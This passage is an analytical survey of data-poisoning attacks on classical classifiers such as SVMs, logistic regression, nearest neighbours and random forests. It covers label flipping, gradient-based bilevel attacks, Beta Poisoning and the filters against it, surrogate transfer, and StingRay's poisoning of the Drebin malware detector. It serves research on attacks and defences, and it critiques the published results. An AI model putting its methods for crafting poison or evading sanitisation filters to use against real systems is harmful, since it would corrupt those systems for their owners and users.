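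A spam message with a value of 5.2 gets through once the inserted message's value passes 4.4. Accuracy doesn't change before that point, so the attacker can't use it to tell which way to move the inserted message, but they can use the hinge loss. With the inserted message at 4, the loss on this spam message is 0.8, and moving the inserted message up by 0.1 adds about 0.04. But an inserted message below 2 has no effect on the SVM, and neither does moving it slightly.

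### The first label-flipping attack

*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) considers both random label flips and flips chosen by an attacker. The attacker generates many candidate sets of flips, trains an SVM on each and keeps the most harmful set. In generating these sets, the attacker is more likely to flip examples deep inside their own class. Such an example has an α of zero under its true label, but flipping the label puts it far on the wrong side of the boundary, where its α can rise to *C*. Flipping an example near the boundary does less harm, because the SVM already tolerates some errors there. The attacker also draws a random line and favours positive examples on one side and negative examples on the other, so that the flips rotate the boundary instead of cancelling each other out.

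The same paper proposed correcting the kernel values as a defence. If every label flips independently with probability μ, the product of two different examples' labels is multiplied on average by (1 − 2μ)², which is 0.64 for a flip rate of 10%. Training with these smaller products spreads the α values over more examples, so each example has less influence. But the correction assumes random flips. When other researchers tested the corrected SVM a year later, it resisted those but still suffered badly from flips chosen by an attacker.

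### The attacker's problem contains the learner's

In 2012 the same three researchers turned from labels to features, with an insertion attack that moves a poison point to wherever it does the most harm. They stated the task as two nested problems, a form known as bilevel optimisation. Let *T* be the clean training set, *P* the poison and *V* a validation set of correctly labelled examples that the attacker uses to measure damage:

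- The attacker chooses *P* to **maximise** the loss of *f* on *V*.
- The learner chooses *f* to **minimise** the training loss on *T* and *P* together.

The problem is difficult because the attacker cannot change *f* directly. Each candidate for *P* produces a different classifier, so in principle the attacker has to retrain to evaluate each candidate. For a targeted attack, the first line instead minimises the loss on the chosen inputs with the labels the attacker wants, and the second line is unchanged.

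This is still the usual way to state a poisoning attack, for both classifiers and regression models, which predict numbers instead of categories. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses it and notes that attackers can optimise the poison points one at a time, in small batches or all together. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) applies it to a regression model with 100 training points. Although the attacker could change the data by only 3% of the size of the target values, the validation error more than doubled.

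### Deriving the gradient

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, avoided blind retraining by working out how the trained SVM responds to a small movement of the poison point. Their starting point was the set of conditions that any SVM solution satisfies, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions. They divide the training examples into three groups:

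| Group | Position | α |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve points | outside the strip, *y*ᵢ*f*(*x*ᵢ) > 1 | 0 |
| Margin points | on the edge of the strip, *y*ᵢ*f*(*x*ᵢ) = 1 | between 0 and *C* |
| Error points | inside the strip or misclassified, *y*ᵢ*f*(*x*ᵢ) < 1 | *C* |

A further condition is that Σ αᵢ*y*ᵢ = 0.

Let the poison point *x*ₚ, with label *y*ₚ, move by a tiny amount, and write d for the resulting change in any quantity. As long as no example switches groups, reserve points keep an α of zero and error points keep an α of *C*. Only the α values of the margin points and the constant *b* can change. Margin points have to stay on the edge of the strip, so their scores can't change. For every margin point *i*, therefore,

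Σ *y*ⱼ*K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) dαⱼ + d*b* + αₚ*y*ₚ d*K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ₚ) = 0,

where the sum runs over the margin points. The further condition adds one more equation, Σ *y*ⱼ dαⱼ = 0. With 20 margin points, this makes 21 linear equations in 21 unknowns, which a computer solves at once. (If *x*ₚ is an error point, αₚ is constant. If it is a margin point, αₚ becomes another unknown, and the requirement that *x*ₚ stay on the edge supplies another equation.)

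The same expression gives the change in the score of any validation example *x*ₖ:

d*f*(*x*ₖ) = Σ *y*ⱼ*K*(*x*ₖ, *x*ⱼ) dαⱼ + d*b* + αₚ*y*ₚ d*K*(*x*ₖ, *x*ₚ).

The last term is the direct effect of moving the poison point, and the others are the resulting changes in the SVM's parameters. Summing −*y*ₖ d*f*(*x*ₖ) over all validation examples with a hinge loss above zero gives the change in the attacker's objective. Doing this for each feature of *x*ₚ gives the gradient, the direction in which the validation loss rises fastest.

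The attack then repeats a short loop:

1. Copy an example from the class under attack, flip its label and add it to the training set.
2. Update the SVM.
3. Compute the gradient of the validation loss.
4. Move the poison point a small, fixed distance in that direction.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the loss barely changes.

The steps have to be small because the equations hold only while every example stays in its group. If the starting point lies too close to the class whose label it carries, it may become a reserve point, and then the gradient is zero and the attack stalls. With a straight boundary, the damage has no natural limit, because the dot product *K*(*x*ₚ, *x*) keeps growing as the poison point moves outward. The attacker therefore has to confine the point to a box of plausible values. In a test on artificial data with two features, the linear attack ended in a corner of that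 box.

### One image among a hundred

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose 28 × 28 pixel images give the classifier 784 features. They trained linear SVMs with *C* = 1 to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0, using only 100 training images and 500 validation images for each pair. In the runs they show, the clean SVMs misclassified 2–5% of images. Adding one optimised image to the training set raised the error to 15–20%.

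About 1% poison cut accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Kearns and Li's bound for this rate is an error of only about 1%, so nearly all of the damage comes from the way the SVM learns. The drop was also much larger than the one caused by the random mislabelled image that each run started from. The optimised images look like blurred hybrids. A 7 labelled "1" loses its slant at the bottom, and a 4 labelled "0" gains a ring of noise.

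The training set had only 100 images, which is few for 784 features. A flat boundary in that many dimensions can usually separate 101 images however they are labelled, so the SVM can fit the poisoned image instead of misclassifying it. The 15–20% error also comes from example runs. In a second experiment, the average error over many random draws rose steadily as the attacker added more images, but the error varied a lot between draws, which the researchers attributed to the small datasets. They didn't test whether poisoning 1% of a much larger training set would do the same harm.

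SecML's *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models*, a tutorial for a Python library that includes the attack, shows a much smaller effect. It also starts with 100 training points, but they have only two features, and the SVM uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which measures similarity by distance and allows a curved boundary. Twenty optimised points lower the accuracy from 94% to 88%, or six more errors on 100 test points. A single point did more damage in the MNIST runs, which used the same attack on the same type of classifier.

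Biggio and colleagues openly assume that their attacker knows the training data and chooses the poison's label. A spammer can't choose the label if users label the mail. The attack also produces a list of feature values, and someone must then create a real object with those values. This is easy for an image, where the features are the pixels, but much harder for an email or a program.

### Choosing which labels to flip

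An attacker who can change only labels cannot adjust them gradually, because each label is either flipped or not. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried to find the true optimum by checking them all, and gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation.

Their own attack, ALFA, replaces the two-level problem with an easier one. It looks for a relabelled training set that the original SVM would fit badly but a new SVM could fit well. A new SVM that fits those labels must predict different labels from many of the original ones. ALFA includes two copies of every training example, one with each label, and gives each copy a share between zero and one. It then alternates between two standard problems, training an SVM with the current shares and adjusting the shares to suit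 that SVM within the attacker's budget. After five to ten rounds the shares settle, and the attacker flips the labels whose flipped copies have the largest shares. For 300 examples this took about three seconds.

The experiments used ten public datasets and compared ALFA with random flips and with two simple rules, which flip the labels of the examples nearest to the boundary or furthest from it. The table shows, for five of the datasets, the percentage of labels each method had to flip before the SVM's error reached 50%, which is no better than guessing. Each training set had 200 examples, and the figures are averages over 60 repetitions.

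| Dataset | Linear, random | Linear, furthest | Linear, ALFA | RBF, random | RBF, furthest | RBF, ALFA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a9a | 43.7 | 27.1 | 29.8 | 31.5 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| acoustic | 41.5 | 18.8 | 17.3 | 16.3 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| covtype | 37.0 | 24.6 | 22.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| dna | 42.5 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 31.6 | 17.0 |
| satimage | 45.4 | 29.8 | 25.5 | 41.8 | 28.7 | 22.3 |

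Random flipping had to change between 37% and 47% of the labels to ruin the linear SVM on the ten datasets. This fits Angluin and Laird's result that randomly flipped labels remain informative as long as fewer than half are wrong. Attacks that chose which labels to flip usually needed far fewer flips. Xiao and colleagues write that ALFA needed fewer flips than the other methods with both kernels, but their figures support this only for the RBF kernel, where ALFA needed the fewest on all ten datasets. With the linear kernel and 200 examples, ALFA needed fewer flips than every other method on four datasets. Flipping the furthest examples, which requires training one SVM and sorting the examples, did better than ALFA on another four.

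The very low figures for the RBF kernel should be treated with some caution. On covtype, randomly flipping 6.6% of the labels was enough to raise the error to 50%, which suggests that the SVM was not much better than guessing before the attack. The researchers used the same error penalty for every dataset. The required percentage also rose with the amount of training data. On a9a, ALFA needed 7.7% with 100 examples, 12.0% with 200 and 14.1% with 300.

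Flipping the labels of the furthest examples sometimes pushed the error well above 50%. That figure overstates the damage, because the owner of a two-class filter that is wrong 60% of the time can reverse every answer and be right 60% of the time.

*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) compared four attacks on five datasets, this time with 500 training examples and settings chosen by cross-validation on the clean data. The first was a revised version of ALFA. The second applied the 2012 gradient method to labels. It let them take any value in a range, climbed the gradient and gradually converted the most changed labels into real flips. The third looked for the flips that rotate the decision boundary the most. The fourth, correlated clusters, started from random single flips, repeatedly tried adding others and kept the combinations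 that caused the most errors.

With 20% of the labels flipped, all four attacks raised the error to nearly 50%, while random flips and the two simple rules barely reached 30%. The correlated-clusters attack did the most damage overall but took much longer to run. On artificial data with a parabolic boundary, it raised the error of an RBF SVM from 2.5% to 21.75% with 10% of the labels flipped.

These are large effects, but less surprising than the one-image result on MNIST. On the worst possible data, chosen label flips at a rate of 20% can force an error of 2η, or 40%, on any deterministic rule, so an error near 50% is no proof that the SVM is an especially fragile learner. (Xiao and colleagues also cite η/(1 − η) as the minimum error under random label noise. It is actually Kearns and Li's bound for malicious errors.)

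Xiao and colleagues found that flipping labels could distort a curved boundary more easily than a straight one, which went against earlier theory. With an RBF kernel, which gives a curved boundary, *K* never exceeds one, so no single point can change the score by more than *C*, however extreme its features. Theorists had recommended such bounded kernels for this reason, but an attacker who flips labels doesn't need extreme features.

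### Local optima and learners without a gradient

A gradient attack stops at the first peak it reaches, and the validation loss has many peaks. The 2012 attack also places its points one after another, so the position of each point doesn't depend on where later ones go. For both reasons, the published damage is a lower limit on what an attacker with the same powers could do. If the attack fails against some classifier, the classifier may be robust, or the search may have missed a stronger attack.

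Finding the optimal attack remains hard. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) reports that commercial software could solve its version of the problem exactly only for a toy case with one poison point and at most two features of each type. It therefore proposes a heuristic that looks for strong attacks but doesn't guarantee the best one. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) applies global optimisation to attacks on logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. It notes that earlier gradient attacks on SVMs and logistic regression did not certify that their solutions were optimal.

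The method also needs a learner whose solution changes smoothly with its training data. Neural networks meet this condition, but retraining one for each step takes too much computation. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), researchers avoided this with approximations such as back-gradient descent, which doesn't solve the learner's problem in full. Decision trees don't meet the condition. Moving a training point slightly usually leaves the tree unchanged, until at some threshold it picks a different split and changes abruptly, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Nearest neighbours with a majority vote has the same problem. An attack like correlated clusters, which only retrains and counts errors, could in principle work on any of these learners, but it would need a great many training runs.

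Knowledge of the model is less of an obstacle than it seems, since an attacker can run the whole procedure on a surrogate.

### Doing without the two-level problem

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, asked whether poisoning a linear classifier (the nut) requires such complex optimisation (the hammer). Their alternative, Beta Poisoning, puts mislabelled points in the middle of a class, where genuine examples are densest. A straight boundary can't isolate these points, so the learner must either misclassify them or move the boundary into the class.

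The attacker picks a class to attack and estimates how densely its examples lie around any point by adding up bell curves centred on each known example. The poison point is a weighted sum of a few randomly chosen examples of that class, and the weights are the β values that give the attack its name. The attack adjusts the weights by gradient ascent until the density stops rising, then gives the point the label of another class. It worked well when adjusting 15 weights instead of 784 pixel values on MNIST, and 30 weights instead of 3,072 pixel values on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The attacker never trains the victim's model, and can use a separate sample of similar examples instead of the victim's training data.

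Beta Poisoning puts the poison near the middle of a class. When Cinà and colleagues plotted the validation loss for every possible position in a simple two-dimensional example, the loss was highest in a corner, far from the middle. Beta Poisoning nevertheless did about as much damage in their experiments as the gradient attacks, and sometimes more when *C* was high. They tested linear SVMs and logistic regression on two pairs of MNIST digits, with 400 training images, and two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with 300. The poison made up as much as 20% of the combined training set.

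The difference in computing time was much clearer. The table gives the seconds needed to generate all the poison for one pair of classes at the 20% rate, with *C* = 1:

| Classifier | Images | Gradient attack | Beta Poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVM | MNIST, 4 and 0 | 123 | 11 |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 4 and 0 | 261 | 11 |
| SVM | CIFAR-10, frog and ship | 116 | 7 |
| Logistic regression | CIFAR-10, frog and ship | 16,851 | 9 |

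The third and fourth rows probably differ so much because each gradient requires solving a system of linear equations, which is much larger for logistic regression than for an SVM. An SVM has about one equation for each margin point, so at most about 300 for a training set of 300 images. Logistic regression has one for each model parameter, which means more than 3,000 on CIFAR-10, and the time for an exact solution grows with the cube of the number of equations. Nearly five hours for 75 poison images is a real obstacle, while two minutes for an SVM is manageable, at least at this scale.

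Cinà and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need to solve the two-level optimisation problem to poison a linear classifier, which seems right as practical advice. But they describe the gradient attacks as solving that problem exactly, when these attacks stop at a local maximum. Matching them therefore doesn't show that Beta Poisoning comes close to the worst case, because the gradient attacks may equally fall well short of it. The plot with the most damaging position in the corner suggests that they do, though it covers only one poison point in two dimensions.

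In both types of classifier, the damage grew with *C*. This is consistent with the SVM's equations, in which *C* is the upper limit on the α of any one example. Lowering *C* is easy to try, but it may also reduce accuracy on clean data.

The attack exploits the straight boundary, so it should work less well on models whose boundary can curve around the poisoned points. Kara, Köprücü and Gursoy (2022) tested it on both kinds of model in *Beta poisoning attacks against machine learning models* and showed that it is effective on linear ones.

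### Filters against Beta Poisoning

Points that all come from averaging examples of the same class end up looking alike. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, based four filters on this observation. Each one inspects the training set before training and flags suspicious examples:

- The **proximity** filter flags an example if its average distance to its nearest neighbours is unusually small. The neighbours are the closest 10% of the dataset.
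- The **neighbourhood** filter flags an example if the majority label among the closest 10% differs from the majority label among the closest 20%.
- The **clustering** filter measures how far the examples of one class are from the centre of the other, groups them by that distance and flags the closest group.
- The **mean-distance** filter does the same with a fixed threshold instead of groups.

The tests of the filters used one pair of classes from each of three image collections, with a stated poisoning rate of 20%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poison, and recall is the share of the poison that the filter flagged. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

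| Filter | MNIST precision / recall | CIFAR-10 precision / recall | CIFAR-100 precision / recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proximity | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 96.6% |
| Neighbourhood | 54.5% / 100% | 61.9% / 98.0% | 39.3% / 95.0% |
| Clustering | 100% / 100% | 95.2% / 100% | 100% / 98.3% |
| Mean distance | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98.3% / 98.3% |

Three of the filters are nearly perfect. The neighbourhood filter also finds the poison, but it discards many genuine examples too, especially near the boundary between the classes. The study also reports each filter's "accuracy", the share of training examples it correctly sorted into poison and clean, which is a different measure from a classifier's test accuracy. The neighbourhood filter scores 83.0% on MNIST and 74.7% on CIFAR-100. A filter that flagged nothing would score 80% if a fifth of the data were poison. The printed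 figures for CIFAR-100 better fit a poison share of about one sixth, or 20 poison images for every 100 clean ones, in which case that filter would score 83%.

Gulciftci and Gursoy got the perfect scores by choosing the thresholds that gave the best results, which requires knowing which examples are poison. A defender with a new dataset would have to guess the threshold. For the proximity filter, the best threshold was a distance between 3 and 5. Below 3, the filter missed much of the poison, and above 5 it began to discard genuine images. The study also doesn't measure the accuracy of a classifier trained on the filtered data, although with perfect filtering it would match the clean baseline.

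These filters are specific to one attack. Most outlier filters flag examples unusually far from the rest, while the proximity filter flags examples unusually close together. It would probably miss a single gradient-optimised point far from the other data. On email it might flag newsletters, since thousands of nearly identical copies are normal.

Gulciftci and Gursoy leave attacks designed to evade their filters to future work. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, had already developed three attacks that got past a broad range of common filters, including some based on nearest neighbours. An attacker could try to evade the proximity filter by spreading the poison points out a little. Nobody has yet measured how much damage Beta Poisoning would still do if its points were as far apart as genuine images.

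## Attackers who do not know the model, from 2017

The gradient attacks on SVMs assume a white-box attacker, but most outsiders know much less. A spammer, for example, can find out which messages reach an inbox, but not whether naive Bayes or an SVM classified them.

Researchers use the term "black-box poisoning" for two kinds of attack that don't require knowing the victim's model. In a surrogate attack, the attacker trains a stand-in model and optimises the poison against it, hoping that the same poison will damage the real model. In a model-free attack, the attacker follows a rule that doesn't depend on the victim's classifier, such as flipping labels at random. A surrogate attack can fail because the stand-in was a poor copy, and a model-free attack can fail because it doesn't involve searching for the most harmful changes.

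### Label flips computed on a surrogate

In *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, Zhao, An and colleagues (2017) say they are the first to study whether poisoning carries over from one model to another. Their attacker knows the whole training set but not the learning algorithm, and may flip a fixed number of labels.

The attacker starts by deciding which classifier the owner should end up with. For an indiscriminate attack, this is a classifier trained on the same data with every label reversed. For a targeted attack, it is one that gives the chosen inputs the labels the attacker wants. Let *w*\* be the weights of that classifier and *w* the weights that the surrogate learns from the poisoned data. The attacker tries to turn *w* towards *w*\* by maximising the cosine of the angle between them:

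*w*·*w*\* / (‖*w*‖ ‖*w*\*‖).

The search gives each label a number between zero and one, adjusts these numbers to increase the cosine, flips the labels with the largest numbers and retrains the surrogate. A linear SVM's weights, *w*, are the sum of αᵢ*y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ over the training examples. Calculating the exact effect of each label on *w* would be slow, so the attack treats the α values as fixed, which makes the effect of changing *y*ᵢ proportional to αᵢ*x*ᵢ. But the α values change when the SVM retrains, and this approximation assigns no effect to an example with an α of zero, even though flipping its label can do a lot of harm. This may be one reason why Zhao and colleagues ran each attack 50 times and kept the best result.

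On an artificial dataset of 100 points, 20 label flips moved the decision boundary of each of five models close to the one the attacker wanted. The flipped points were much the same for all five, which suggests that attacks transfer because different learners depend on many of the same examples. Zhao and colleagues then computed attacks on five surrogates and tried them on eight victim models. Attacks computed on the linear surrogates (an SVM, logistic regression and a least-squares SVM) worked significantly better than those computed on SVMs with polynomial or RBF kernels.

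### Why poison made for one model harms another

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for transfer. Its black-box attacker knows less than Zhao's. The attacker knows which features the victim uses, but not its training data or type of classifier, and can't query it. They then collect similar data, train a surrogate on it and move poison points to maximize the surrogate's validation loss.

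Let *g* be the gradient of the target's validation loss with respect to the position of a poison point, and let *ĝ* be the same gradient for the surrogate. A small move δ raises the target's loss by about δ·*g*. If the move can have length ε, a white-box attacker moves in the direction of *g* and raises the loss by ε‖*g*‖. An attacker who knows only the surrogate moves in the direction of *ĝ* and raises it by

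ε(*ĝ*·*g*)/‖*ĝ*‖ = ε‖*g*‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients.

Suppose a poison email has two adjustable features, the target's gradient is (3, 4) and ε is 0.1. The white-box attacker gains 0.5. A surrogate with gradient (4, 3) gives a gain of 0.48, because the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 0.96. A surrogate with gradient (4, −3) gives no gain, because its gradient is at right angles to the target's.

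The length of *g* measures how sensitive the target is to poison, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The cosine, called gradient alignment, is the share of the white-box gain that carries over to the target. Demontis and colleagues add a third quantity, the variance of the surrogate's loss when it is trained on different samples of the same kind of data. If the variance is high, a position may look very harmful on the surrogate only because of the particular sample, and may do little harm to the target.

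All three quantities depend on the model's complexity, meaning how closely it can fit its training data. In an SVM, complexity rises with *C*. A high *C* allows larger α values, which increase the gradient's magnitude and make the target more vulnerable.

The main poisoning experiment used handwritten 8s and 9s, with 500 clean training images and up to 125 poison images, or 20% of the combined set. The surrogates were linear SVMs, RBF SVMs, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, which fit a linear score by least squares with a penalty on large weights. Each came in a simple and a complex version, and for the linear SVM, *C* was 0.01 in the simple version and 100 in the complex one.

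Poisoning harmed complex targets more than simple ones of the same type. The best surrogate was usually about as complex as the target, although attacks built on simple logistic and ridge surrogates also transferred well to linear classifiers. Gradient alignment mattered more than low variance, and among the SVM surrogates higher variance even went with better transfer. These results qualify Zhao and colleagues' preference for linear surrogates but don't contradict it, since Zhao and colleagues flipped labels and Demontis and colleagues changed features.

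In some cases, poison from a surrogate did more damage than a white-box attack on the target. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) reports the usual order, with the white-box attack doing more damage, for a gradient attack on linear regression. The formula doesn't allow a surrogate to do better, because a cosine can't exceed one, but it covers only one small step. The attack takes many steps and stops at a local peak, and a smoother surrogate can lead it to a higher one.

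The pattern was similar with 300 training photographs of faces, but the difference between simple and complex surrogates was no longer statistically significant. Demontis and colleagues attributed this to the small training sets.

They also tried the poisoned digits on random forests of 100 trees, which were quite robust. They attribute this to a forest's ability to fit a few strange images without changing its predictions for the others. However, forests have no gradient to follow, so every poison image had been optimised against some other type of model. The experiment therefore shows that forests resist poison designed for SVMs and linear classifiers, but not whether they resist poison designed for forests.

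### Attackers who don't know the features

Security companies often publish their algorithm but keep some of its features secret. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, argue that "black-box" is too crude a description of what attackers of such systems know. Their FAIL model describes an attacker by four questions:

- **Features:** which features do they know?
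- **Algorithm:** how much do they know about the learning algorithm?
- **Instances:** which training examples do they have?
- **Leverage:** which features can they change?

One of the test systems uses tweets and public databases to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. An attacker can post tweets but can't edit the databases, so they have limited influence over the predictions even if they know every feature.

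Suciu and colleagues used the model to test StingRay, a targeted clean-label attack that works as follows:

1. Choose a training example that resembles the target and already has the label the attacker wants for it.
2. Copy some of the target's features into that example.
3. Discard the result if it does too much harm to the surrogate's other predictions.
4. Add it to the training set, retrain the surrogate, and repeat until the surrogate misclassifies the target or the attacker reaches a limit.

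The attack on Drebin, a linear SVM that detects Android malware, added features of a malicious app to harmless apps. The attacker could put up to 425 of these altered apps in the training set, about 0.5% of it. An attacker who knew a fifth of Drebin's 545,333 features succeeded in 79% of attempts against a surrogate model they had trained, but in at most 5% against Drebin itself. With three fifths of the features, the success rates were 77% against the surrogate and at most 13% against Drebin. When the attacker instead trained the surrogate with a different algorithm from Drebin's, the rates were 42% against the surrogate and at least 33% against Drebin.

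In this test, hiding features protected the victim much better than hiding the algorithm. The attacker's success rate against their own surrogate model was a poor guide to their success against the victim. It was highest when the attacker knew least about the features, because the surrogate was then easy to fool.

A clean-label attack also depends on the poison getting the label the attacker wants. The researchers built 19,632 altered apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, whose antivirus engines supply Drebin's labels. They report that 89% passed as harmless. This figure leaves out 7,785 files that VirusTotal labeled malicious, probably because antivirus engines had begun to flag the original apps. Including them lowers the rate to 54%. An attacker could avoid most of these rejections by checking the original apps first.

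Suciu and colleagues also report success against a random forest that predicts data breaches. This is consistent with the digit experiment, where random forests were robust, because a targeted attack can succeed without lowering accuracy.

### Flipping rules that need no model

Random flipping is the simplest model-free attack, and its results vary a lot when there are few flips. In the ten-message spam filter, flipping one random training label lowers the decision tree's accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. Flipping message 2 has no effect, while flipping message 1, 3 or 5 lowers accuracy by 50 points, so an attacker who can retrain the tree will pick one of those three. A single random trial that flipped message 2 would make the tree look immune.

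Distance-based rules flip the labels of the examples furthest from a chosen reference. The version already tried on SVMs measures distance from the decision boundary, which can't be found without a model. An attacker who has only the data can instead measure each example's distance from the average of its class.

*Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models* (Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that divides the training set into clusters of similar examples, each around a central point. In each chosen cluster, it changes just over half of the labels to the cluster's rarest class, so that the majority label becomes wrong. It starts with the smallest clusters, which need the fewest flips, and continues until the budget runs out.

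Suppose a training set of 1,000 messages includes four clusters of 49, each with a single correct label. Flipping 25 labels in each cluster, 100 in total, changes all four majorities. A classifier that gives every message its cluster's majority label then misclassifies the 196 messages in those clusters. Tavallali and colleagues prove that if the clusters are fixed, the number of added errors can't exceed twice the number of flips. The theoretical limit for chosen label flips has the same factor of two.

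The damage will differ if the victim divides the data differently. A nearest-neighbour classifier with *k* = 1, for example, copies the label of the nearest stored message, so it would still classify roughly half of each poisoned cluster correctly.

Tavallali and colleagues tested the attack on several classifiers, including decision trees, RBF models and nearest neighbours. They judged each attack by the lowest error that any of these classifiers achieved, so an attack scored well only if it damaged all of them. Their rule did at least as much damage as random flips and as flips of examples that a forest or boosted trees classified with low confidence.

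These are fairly weak competitors. Low-confidence examples lie near the boundary, where flips had already proved less harmful to SVMs. The attacker also didn't need to know the victim's model, but on three of the four main datasets it found the clusters using 80% of the data, while the victims trained on 20%. Tavallali and colleagues report that the attack still raised the error significantly when the attacker and victims had the same share of the data.

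### Flipping the labels of outliers

Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Oriented Poisoning Attack*, combine a surrogate with a fixed rule. They call the attack grey-box because the attacker knows the dataset but not the victim's settings. It has four steps:

1. Train a surrogate with the same type of algorithm as the victim.
2. Measure how far each example is from the surrogate's decision boundary.
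3. Give the furthest example a different class label, then do the same for the next furthest.
4. Stop when the chosen share of labels, between 5% and 25%, has changed.

The attack never checks whether a flip does any damage. It also measures distance differently for each classifier. For an SVM it uses the score, for nearest neighbours the distance to the furthest of an example's neighbours, and for a decision tree the depth at which the example ends up. Depth is a doubtful substitute for distance. A tree often needs many tests to separate an example from close neighbours of another class, so a deep example may be near a boundary. The tree in the ten-message filter has only one test, so every message is at the same depth and the attacker cannot rank them. The trees and forests may therefore have faced a weaker attack than the other classifiers.

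The best-known results come from the iris dataset, which records four measurements of flowers from three species. The table shows how much accuracy fell with 15% of the labels flipped. The last column converts each drop into the number of additional flowers misclassified, assuming a test set of 57.

| Classifier | Accuracy drop | Additional flowers misclassified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 56.07 | 32 |
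| Nearest neighbours | 22.81 | 13 |
| Random forest | 17.52 | 10 |
| Decision tree | 12.28 | 7 |

Readers have to work out the size of the test set from the results. Paracha and colleagues say they used 25% of the data for testing and list 170 rows, which would give 42 or 43 test flowers. The standard iris dataset has 150 rows, which would give 38. But the drops in accuracy in the table fit a test set of 57, in which each flower accounts for 1.75 percentage points. Most of the accuracies they report for different values of *k* fit a test set of 38, in which each flower accounts for 2.63 points.

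The decision tree's result differs from the forest's by only three flowers, and the forest's differs from that of nearest neighbours by another three, so a different random split could easily change the order. The journal version, *Outlier-oriented poisoning attack* (2025), gives the same four figures and again describes trees and forests as the most resilient.

Naive Bayes did much worse than the others with 15% of the labels flipped, but its result is odd too, because flipping 25% did less harm. At 15%, its accuracy fell 56 points from a clean baseline of 93% to about 37%, close to guessing among three species. At 25%, its accuracy was 56%, a drop of 37 points. Nearest neighbours dropped more at that rate, by 40 points.

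The nearest-neighbour figures are also inconsistent. In the separate test of *k*, 15% poison lowered accuracy on iris by 13 points with *k* = 3 and by about 5 with *k* = 5. None of the four values of *k* tested gave a drop close to the 22.81 points in the table above. On MNIST, which has 70,000 images and so avoids the problem of a tiny test set, 25% poison lowered the decision tree's accuracy by 15 points. It lowered the accuracy of nearest neighbours by 21 points with *k* = 5, but by only 13 with *k* = 3 and 9 with *k* = 15. Whether nearest neighbours were more fragile than the tree therefore depended on *k*.

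Two details of the method could matter as much as the choice of classifier. The text describes the test data as clean, but the printed algorithm flips the labels before splitting the data. If the experiments followed the algorithm, some test labels were wrong, and even a classifier unaffected by the poison would appear to lose about 15 points. The tree lost 12 points and the forest lost 18. The printed settings give the surrogate forest only three trees. If the victim forest had the same number, its results are weak evidence about forests of a hundred or more. On a set of 603 skin images, the forest lost about 26 points at 25% poison, compared with 18 for the single tree.

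Paracha and colleagues do not compare their attack with others in the study. They tested random flips separately, but not on the same split, so it is hard to tell whether choosing outliers did more harm than choosing points at random.

### What a weak attack says about a stronger one

An attacker who knows the model can carry out any attack available to one who doesn't, so with the same goal and number of changes, the best white-box attack does at least as much damage as any black-box attack. If an outlier rule makes a classifier misclassify 13 more flowers, a better-informed attacker can cause at least that many extra errors. The same rule might make a decision tree misclassify seven more, but that result sets no upper limit on the errors a better-informed attacker could cause.

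A weak attack result is still useful to an owner whose likely attackers know no more than the one in the test, because it is evidence that this rule does little harm at this poisoning rate on similar data. To support a broader claim of robustness, researchers would need to try attacks designed for the classifier or prove a limit on the damage.

When a surrogate attack fails, the poison's effect on the surrogate helps explain why. If the poison hardly affected the surrogate either, the search may have missed better poison. If it harmed the surrogate but not the target, the two models may depend on different features, as in the Drebin test, or the target may be less sensitive to poison. Trying surrogates more similar to the target would help separate these explanations.

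For a system's owner, a modest attack that needs little knowledge may be a bigger risk than a much more damaging one that needs the full training set. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) takes this into account when scoring the risks to a particular system. The owner answers questions about what a given attacker could do and how much each kind of failure would matter, and the method combines the answers with success rates from published experiments. The resulting score is more informative than a success rate alone, but weaknesses in those experiments also affect the score. If the only published attack on a classifier was a poor one, the score will be too low.

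## Nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests, from 2020

Gradient attacks don't work on nearest neighbours, decision trees or random forests, because moving a poison point slightly usually doesn't change the classifier's predictions. Attackers needed other methods.

Nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests all predict by counting labels, and counts are easier to reason about than the α values of an SVM. Since 2020, researchers have used these counts both to find harmful changes to the training data and to prove, for some inputs, that no attack below a certain size can change the prediction.

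### Random flips and a vote of neighbours

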